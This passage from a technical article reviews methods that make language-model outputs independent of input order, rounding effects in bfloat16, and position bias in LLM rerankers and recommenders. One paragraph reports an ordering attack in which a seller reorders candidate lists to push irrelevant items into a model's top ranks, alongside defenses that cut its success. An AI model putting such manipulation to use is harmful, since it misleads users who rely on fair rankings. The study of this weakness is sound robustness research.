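Yoon and colleagues compared the methods on longer lists using Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns show accuracy on the *Lost in the Middle* questions, averaged over different positions of the relevant document, and the last shows average accuracy on reordered MMLU questions.

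| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 65.5 |
| Parallel Context Windows | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5 | 26.3 | 14.1 | 31.6 |
| PINE | 58.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 63.6 |
| RoToR | 61.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 62.8 |

The methods that isolate segments got much worse as the list grew. Parallel Context Windows did so badly that the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues had already found in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) that this method made models misunderstand questions and draw false inferences in step-by-step reasoning. They also noted that its evaluation on classification tasks lacked a simple but strong baseline, a weighted sum of the predictions from separate windows.

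The low MMLU score for Set-Based Prompting conflicts with the original results of McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who used unlabeled options in quotation marks. Yoon and colleagues used a newer model and lettered options. But labels alone don't explain the difference, because adding numbers to the options improved accuracy in the original study.

RoToR's advantage of 7 points with 20 documents can't come from sorting alone. Alphabetical order puts the relevant document in no particular position, so an ordinary model with a sorted prompt should score about 53 percent, its average over positions. The advantage may come from letting the documents attend to one another. But for Qwen1.5 4B, RoToR and the ordinary model were about equally accurate with 20 documents.

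Invariance also removes the benefit of a good order. Given 20 documents, the ordinary Qwen1.5 7B answered 72.5 percent of the questions correctly when the relevant document came first, while RoToR scored about 63 percent wherever that document appeared. A search engine that usually puts the right document at the top might therefore work better with the ordinary model.

### Fine-tuning with a set mask

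*Set-LLM* adapts the weights to the new inputs through fine-tuning. It replaces the causal mask in the prompt with attention in both directions, and then removes only the connections between different segments of the same set. In the running example, the result is:

| Token | Position | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| fastest | 1 | all the others |
| red | 2 | fastest, car, answer |
| car | 3 | fastest, red, answer |
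| bus | 2 | fastest, answer |
| old | 2 | fastest, bike, answer |
| bike | 3 | fastest, old, answer |
| answer | 7 | all the others |

Segments can't attend to one another directly, but information can pass between them through the rest of the prompt. "Fastest" collects information from all three segments in one layer, and "bus" can attend to "fastest" in the next. In Set-Based Prompting, "fastest" can't attend to the segments, so this path doesn't exist. The position numbers after the set also continue from the total number of tokens, so the design uses as many positions as an ordinary prompt.

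Besides providing invariance, the set mask preserves which words belong to the same segment. Suppose the segments are "Ann likes tea" and "Bob likes rice", both starting at position 2. If all tokens could attend to one another, the model couldn't distinguish this prompt from one with "Ann likes rice" and "Bob likes tea", because both contain the same words at the same positions. The mask prevents this confusion by stopping tokens in one segment from attending to tokens in the other.

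The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B with each combination of mask and positions. The table shows each model's accuracy on ARC's science questions, both averaged over all orders of the answer options and in the worst order for each question.

| Mask | Positions | Average order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Causal | None | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Full attention | None | 32.1% | 32.1% |
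| Full attention | Ordinary | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Full attention | Set | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Set | Set | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The results agree with the proof. Removing only the positions or only the causal mask doesn't give invariance. Removing both does, but the model then treats the whole prompt as a bag of words and loses 23 points. Set-LLM, in the last row, is slightly better than the ordinary model in an average order and 34 points better in the worst order. A majority vote of the ordinary model over all 24 orders scored 58.9 percent, about one point more, but took 24 runs per question.

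The next table compares five models on ARC after additional training on about 10,000 examples of instructions and answers.

| Base model | Ordinary: average / worst order | Ordinary: majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 / 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 / 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 / 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 / 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 / 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

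On ARC, Set-LLM beats the ordinary model's average accuracy across orders by 6 to 9 points for the two smallest models and by 1 to 2 points for the two larger Llama models, but it doesn't for Gemma 7B. Majority voting beats Set-LLM for the three largest models. Across ARC and three other multiple-choice benchmarks, Set-LLM beats the average in 18 of 20 comparisons and majority voting in 16. Set-LLM will keep much of its advantage over the worst order in larger models as long as some orders still give them low accuracy, but it may not keep its gain over the average.

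Gemma 2B's improvement also carried over to benchmarks it wasn't fine-tuned on. Set-LLM did best in 10 of the 12 cases where the researchers fine-tuned the model on one benchmark and tested it on another. But all four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so this is weak evidence about tasks such as summarizing a set of documents.

### Why a proof can fail on hardware

The induction, like the proof for set networks, assumes exact arithmetic. But the bfloat16 format keeps only about two to three decimal digits. For example, the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078.

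Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum when the software rounds each result to bfloat16. If it adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in that order, 1.003 rounds to 1, and adding the second 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078.

Attention adds up thousands of terms in each head of each layer, so reordering the segments can cause many such differences. Later layers can magnify them. If the final difference changes one generated token, the rest of the text may diverge completely, because each new token depends on those before it.

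For this reason, the Set-LLM researchers trained their models in bfloat16 but evaluated them in 32-bit precision, where numbers near 1 are about 65,000 times closer together. They observed no inconsistencies in these runs. Higher precision makes a changed answer very unlikely but not impossible, and it takes more memory and time. The published running times of Set-LLM and the ordinary model are nearly equal (365 and 358 seconds for ARC), but both are for 32-bit runs. A user who would otherwise run the ordinary model in 16 bits would notice the extra running time.

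Rounding may also explain some of Yoon and colleagues' results. RoToR's accuracy should be the same wherever the relevant document is placed, but with 20 documents it ranged from 59.6 to 61.4 percent.

Sorting the segments first avoids these differences even in 16-bit arithmetic, provided the hardware always computes the same input in the same way. An ordinary model's answer would still depend on the arbitrary sorted order, but in a design with isolated segments and shared positions, that order affects only the rounding.

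### Marking the set

All these methods require someone to mark where the set begins, where each segment ends and where ordinary text resumes. Set-Based Prompting uses three special markers, which the software removes before running the model. The markers are easy to add in an application that fills a template with documents or answer options, but another program would first have to recognize the set in free text from a user. RoToR supports only one set per prompt, with ordinary text before and after it, while Set-LLM allows several.

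As with lettered options, numbering the documents by their place in the list undoes the guarantee. RoToR's alphabetical sorting is especially vulnerable because sorting numbered documents largely restores their original order. In a list of 30 numbered documents, RoToR's accuracy ranged from 56.2 to 64.6 percent depending on the place of the relevant document, compared with 59.0 to 59.5 percent without the numbers.

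A developer also needs access to the model's mask and position numbers. Open-weight models provide this access, though McIlroy-Young and colleagues had to write separate code for each model family. Customers of a company that offers its model only through a text interface generally don't have it.

There is least evidence about the models people use most. Set-LLM's largest base model has 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 110 billion, but those date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the studies tested models that reason at length before answering. Such a model writes thousands of tokens that attend to the whole set, which might make up for isolating the segments or compound the errors from unfamiliar inputs.

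Training a model to be invariant from the start would avoid the mismatch with its earlier training. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared a Deep Sets-type network with transformers on learning linear functions from examples. The invariant network did better when the test data differed from the training data in various ways. This is encouraging for worked examples, but learning linear functions is far simpler than understanding text.

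## Why do rankings made by language models depend on the initial order?

A search engine can't run a large language model on every page in its index, so many systems work in two stages. A fast retriever selects perhaps 100 candidates, and a slower language model then reranks them. BM25, a common retriever, scores documents by the words they share with the query. Recommender systems use the same two stages for films or books, with a person's history in place of the query. The language model only reorders the candidates it receives, so it can't recover a document the retriever missed, as *Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025) points out.

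In listwise reranking, the prompt contains a whole list of candidates. The model either writes out a new ranking or scores each candidate, and software then sorts the list by score. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) require such scores to be permutation-equivariant, meaning that each candidate keeps its score when the list is reordered.

### Measuring stability and quality

Kendall's tau, the measure τ from the premise experiments, also shows how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) shuffles the candidates several times and averages tau over all pairs of the resulting rankings.

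Quality needs a different measure. With $\text{rel}_r$ for the relevance of the item at rank $r$, the discounted cumulative gain is

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_r\frac{\text{rel}_r}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

and nDCG divides this by the highest DCG that any ranking of the same items could reach. The version nDCG@10 counts only the first ten ranks. Suppose A and B are relevant (1) and C, D and E are not (0).

| Ranking | Tau with the first row | nDCG |
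|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B, A, C, E, D | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| C, A, B, D, E | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| E, D, C, B, A | −1.0 | 0.50 |

A model that switched between the first two rankings when the input order changed would have a perfect nDCG and still be order-sensitive.

### How a sliding window loses a good passage

Early chat models couldn't read 100 passages at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) therefore introduced a sliding window, which starts at the bottom of the list and moves up. With 100 passages, the model ranks places 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to 1 to 20. Each window overlaps the next by ten places, so the ten best passages from each window are ranked again in the next. This takes nine calls, which must run one after another.

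A smaller example has eight passages, a window of four and a step of two. The retriever orders them a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, but the three best are f, g and h, in that order. Suppose the model ranks every window perfectly and keeps the other five passages in the retriever's order.

| Step | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h |
| Rank places 5–8 | a, b, c, d, f, g, h, e |
| Rank places 3–6 | a, b, f, g, c, d, h, e |
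| Rank places 1–4 | f, g, a, b, c, d, h, e |

The third-best passage, h, ends up seventh because only two passages can leave each window. If the retriever had put h at the top, it would have finished third. The final ranking can therefore depend on the initial order even if the model itself is order-independent.

With a window of 20 and a step of 10, a model that never contradicted itself would always find the ten best passages. Real models make mistakes, and these affect passages near the bottom more because they go through more windows. Suppose the model keeps a good passage in the top half of each window 95 percent of the time. A passage that starts in the first ten places is already in the final window, but one that starts in the last ten must be kept in the top half of eight windows to get there, which has a probability of $0.95^8\approx0.66$.

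Newer methods rank several groups at the same time, which raises the same problem in another form. *Deal With It* (Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues, 2026) studies a design with five groups of 20, in which the best four of each group advance to a final call. If the groups are consecutive blocks and the ten best passages are all in the retriever's first 20, six of them are lost. If the passages are instead dealt out like cards, so that each group gets every fifth one, all of the retriever's first 20 can advance. With Gemini 3 Flash, dealing raised average nDCG@10 over ten tests from 54.9 to 57.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The sliding window scored 57.9 but took nine rounds of calls instead of two.

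### How large is the effect?

Two rerankers tested on the same 43 queries, with BM25 as the retriever, show very different losses in nDCG@10.

| Reranker | BM25 order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a sliding window (2023) | 65.8 | 25.2 | 32.8 |
| ResRank (2026) | 73.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 |

After a shuffle, GPT-3.5 scored much lower than BM25's own ranking, which scores 50.6 without reranking. The model in *ResRank* (2026) compresses each passage into one vector and ranks all 100 in a single pass, so its losses must arise in the model rather than from windows.

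*Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 predicted which book a user would read next. Accuracy ranged from 21 percent, about chance, to 37 percent depending on the order of the candidates. With four candidates, the position of the correct item mattered much more than the order of the wrong ones.

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on lists of 25 films or books. For models without special training, Kendall's tau between rankings from different input orders was 0.58 to 0.70, which means that two rankings of the same list disagreed on 15 to 21 percent of pairs. The researchers read the scores from token probabilities, so random sampling did not cause the disagreement.

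They also measured exposure by position, the probability that a candidate at input place $p$ ends up in the top $k$:

$$E_k(p)=P(\text{candidate ranks in the top }k\mid\text{it stood at place }p).$$

With 25 candidates in random order, a model without position bias would give every place a top-five exposure of 20 percent. In Llama 3.2 3B, early places had lower exposure than later ones. But equal exposure doesn't prove that a model is order-independent. A program that ranked candidates at random would also give every place 20 percent, even though its rankings would have an average tau of zero.

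A seller could exploit this sensitivity if the ranking service lets clients choose the input order. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) picked one irrelevant item from each candidate list, whatever its usual rank, tried 50 random orders, and kept the order that ranked it highest. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on film lists, 12 percent of these items ranked outside the top five on average but entered it in at least one order. Across eight models, the rate reached 57 percent on Amazon books. It didn't fall steadily with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The effect may be larger on books because the information about the items is weaker, so position would affect the ranking more.

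### Combining rankings from several orders

Averaging over orders works for rankings too, but it needs a way to average them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, propose permutation self-consistency. The software shuffles the list $m$ times, collects the model's rankings $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$, and returns the ranking closest to all of them:

$$\bar\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d(\sigma_i,\sigma),$$

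where $d$ counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree. If the model returns A, B, C, then A, C, B, then B, A, C, the closest ranking is A, B, C, with two disagreements in total. Finding it can be very slow for long lists in the worst case, but good approximations exist.

With 20 shuffles, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 60.9 to 64.9 when it ranked 20 passages in one call. With 100 passages and a sliding window, it rose only from 75.0 to 75.7. The sliding-window version shuffles passages only within each window, so it can't raise a passage like h that is left behind because of the windowing itself. It also needs 180 calls instead of nine, although five shuffles gave about two thirds of the gain from 20.

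Tang and colleagues prove that the method converges to the true ranking if each output has a random subset of items in the right relative order and the rest in random order. Real errors are often less random, so this guarantee may not apply.

### STELLA: correcting for known biases

STELLA, the method of Ma and colleagues, first measures the bias on examples with known answers. It estimates a matrix whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the model picks place $j$ when the correct item is at place $i$. When the model then picks place $y$ on a new list, Bayes' rule updates the probability $p_i$ that the correct item is at place $i$:

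$$p_i^{\text{new}}\propto p_i\,T_{iy}.$$

Suppose a model choosing between two candidates picks the one listed first 90 percent of the time when that candidate is correct and 60 percent of the time when it isn't. If X is listed first and the model picks it, the odds for X are 0.9 to 0.6, a probability of 60 percent. If the model then picks Y when Y is listed first, the evidence for Y is equally strong and the probability of X returns to 50 percent. STELLA repeats this for up to ten shuffled orders and uses the results with the lowest entropy.

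On four datasets, STELLA's accuracy was 1 to 5 percentage points above GPT-3.5's average. Each dataset had only 200 users, so chance could explain some of these gains. Bito and colleagues later adapted STELLA to rank whole lists and compared it with two other methods. One adds up each item's ranks from three shuffles. The other repeatedly takes the model's top choice, removes it and reshuffles the rest. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films.

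| Method | Model runs per list | Relevant film in top five | Tau across input orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 55.6% | 0.64 |
| Sum of ranks | 3 | 54.8% | 0.75 |
| STELLA | up to 10 | 59.2% | 0.12 |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 56.3% | 0.83 |

STELLA found relevant films most often and made exposure more even, yet its rankings were by far the least consistent. One likely reason is that it learns only from the model's top choice. Ten runs can produce at most ten different top choices from the 25 candidates, so the order of the others depends largely on their positions in the input.

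### Comparing two or a few candidates at a time

Pairwise reranking asks the model which of two documents is more relevant. Comparing all pairs among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, or 9,900 if each pair is compared in both orders. A single pass up the list, comparing each winner with the next document, takes 99 calls and finds one top document. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) reports that finding only the top document took 0.37 seconds, compared with 1.97 seconds for the top five. On one dataset, finding only the top document lowered recall within the first five results from 0.77 to 0.75.

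The result of a single pass can depend on the initial order even if each comparison gives the same answer whichever document is shown first. Suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With the list A, B, C, the pass first compares B with C, then the winner B with A, and A wins. With B, C, A the winner is B, and with C, A, B it is C, so the document that starts at the top wins each time. Setwise methods, which have the model choose from a small group, need fewer calls but can have the same problem, and the order within each group can also matter.

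### Training against position bias

*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the bias to training data. Retrievers tend to put relevant passages near the top, so a model trained on their lists can learn to favor early positions. The paper's method, DebiasFirst, shuffles and rotates each training list so that passages appear evenly across positions. If an existing reranker often moves passages from a given input position to a given output position, DebiasFirst also gives that move less weight in the loss. The table shows average nDCG@10 over ten datasets for a model with 7 billion parameters.

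| Training | Retriever's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Random shuffling removes most of the ten-point loss, and DebiasFirst removes most of the rest. But DebiasFirst was less accurate than RankZephyr, an earlier reranker trained with random shuffling, when the relevant passage was in one of the first three places.

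Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling alone lowered the ordering attack's success rate on films only from 12.0 to 11.7 percent. A penalty for scores that changed with the order lowered it to 0.7 percent on films, and from 48 to 6.7 percent on books.

### InvariRank: one score per candidate

InvariRank, the method in *One Pass, Any Order*, isolates the candidates from each other as Set-Based Prompting does. Its prompt contains instructions and the user's history, followed by the candidates. Each candidate can attend to that shared text but not to other candidates, and all candidates start at the same position number. The score $s_i$ is the average log probability of the candidate's tokens.

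Training uses a loss based on LambdaRank, an established method for learning rankings. For each pair in which candidate $i$ is more relevant than candidate $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij}=|\Delta\text{nDCG}_{ij}|\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant and $\Delta\text{nDCG}_{ij}$ is the change in nDCG if the two trade places. The logarithm shrinks as $s_i$ rises above $s_j$. The factor in front makes errors near the top more costly. In the five-item example, swapping a relevant and an irrelevant item between ranks 1 and 3 changes nDCG by 0.31, while a swap between ranks 4 and 5 changes it by only 0.03.

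Bito and colleagues compared InvariRank with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same scores and loss but left the mask and positions unchanged. They tested both methods on 25 candidates from MovieLens-32M, a collection of film ratings, and from Amazon Books.

| Model and dataset | Tau: ordinary / InvariRank | nDCG@10: ordinary / InvariRank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, films | 0.886 / 0.988 | 0.849 / 0.817 |
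| Llama 3.2 3B, books | 0.776 / 0.983 | 0.411 / 0.387 |
| Mistral 7B, films | 0.877 / 0.994 | 0.870 / 0.852 |
| Mistral 7B, books | 0.741 / 0.985 | 0.462 / 0.417 |

When Llama ranks films, two rankings disagree on about 17 of the 300 pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, and on fewer than two after fine-tuning with InvariRank. InvariRank's nDCG@10 is 0.02 to 0.05 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but both are far better than Llama without fine-tuning, which scored 0.238 on films. Most of the stability comes from the mask: tau was 0.919 with the mask alone and 0.539 with shared positions alone.

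InvariRank's lower quality probably comes from scoring each candidate without access to the others. Its score has the form $s_i=g(H,c_i)$, where $H$ is the user's history and $c_i$ is the candidate. Scoring each candidate in a separate run would in principle give the same results, and the joint run mainly avoids processing the user's history 25 times. Only the training loss compares candidates. The model can learn that one kind of film should score above another for a given user, but it can't detect that two candidates are nearly identical or use one passage to interpret another. Equivariance doesn't require this isolation. PINE and RoToR let segments attend to one another, and *Prism-1* (2026) cites Set-Encoder, a reranker with permutation-invariant attention between passages.

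### Why is tau below 1?

In exact arithmetic, InvariRank's design should give a tau of exactly 1. Bito and colleagues don't explain why the measured tau is lower, but there are several possible causes. Rounding can change the last digits of a score when a candidate moves, which can reverse pairs with nearly equal scores. Tied candidates can also change places if the software breaks ties by input order. A candidate's score may also depend on the candidate before it. A language model predicts each token from the vector of the token before it, so if the score includes a candidate's opening marker, the probability of that marker depends on the end of the previous candidate. Cutting off prompts longer than 4,096 tokens would also affect whichever candidates came last.

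Zhang and colleagues found a tau of 0.992 with their InvariRank-based model and exactly 1.000 when they scored each candidate separately. This suggests that the remaining differences come from putting all candidates in one sequence, but it doesn't show which cause is responsible. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would help, since it should nearly eliminate rounding errors but leave a leak unchanged. The practical effect is small. The ordering attack never succeeded against the InvariRank-based model on films or books, and it succeeded for 0.3 percent of targets on fashion items.

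### The retriever's ranking as evidence

The main argument for letting the initial order affect the result is that the retriever's ranking is evidence of relevance. *ResRank* argues that order sensitivity does less harm in practice because retrievers already put relevant passages near the top. Its results on individual tasks support the idea that the model uses position as a proxy for the retriever's relevance estimate. The table shows nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

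| Task | BM25 alone | ResRank, BM25 order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (Touché) | 44.2 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Tweets about news (Signal) | 33.1 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| Articles on COVID-19 | 59.5 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 82.6 |

On the first two tasks, BM25 alone ranks better than the reranker or nearly as well, and discarding its order hurts the results. On COVID-19 articles, where the reranker is far better than BM25, starting from a random order works better than starting from BM25's. So a fixed bias toward early positions helps when the retriever is good but can hurt when it isn't.

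A system can use the same evidence without relying on position. If $s_i$ is the model's score for candidate $i$ and $b_i$ is the retriever's, software can rank by

$$s_i+w\,b_i .$$

Each candidate keeps its retriever score when the input order changes, so the weighted sum of the retriever's and model's scores is equivariant whenever the model's scores are. A developer can use queries with known answers to choose the retriever's weight $w$, setting it to zero if the retriever is useless. If both scores are log odds of relevance from independent evidence, and the prior probability of relevance is one half, $w=1$ is correct. Retriever odds of 3 to 1 in favor and model odds of 2 to 1 against then combine to 1.5 to 1 in favor. But the retriever and the model read the same text, so their evidence overlaps and a lower weight is usually safer. With $w=0.5$, the same candidate's odds are about 0.87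 to 1, slightly against relevance.

The other option is to attach the retriever's score to each passage in the prompt. None of these reranking studies tested either option against the retriever's order, so it is unclear how much of a good initial order's benefit an explicit score would preserve. DebiasFirst provides some indirect evidence that a reranker can perform well without being sensitive to order. Shuffling the passages barely affected it, and it still had the highest average score in the table when they came in the retriever's order.
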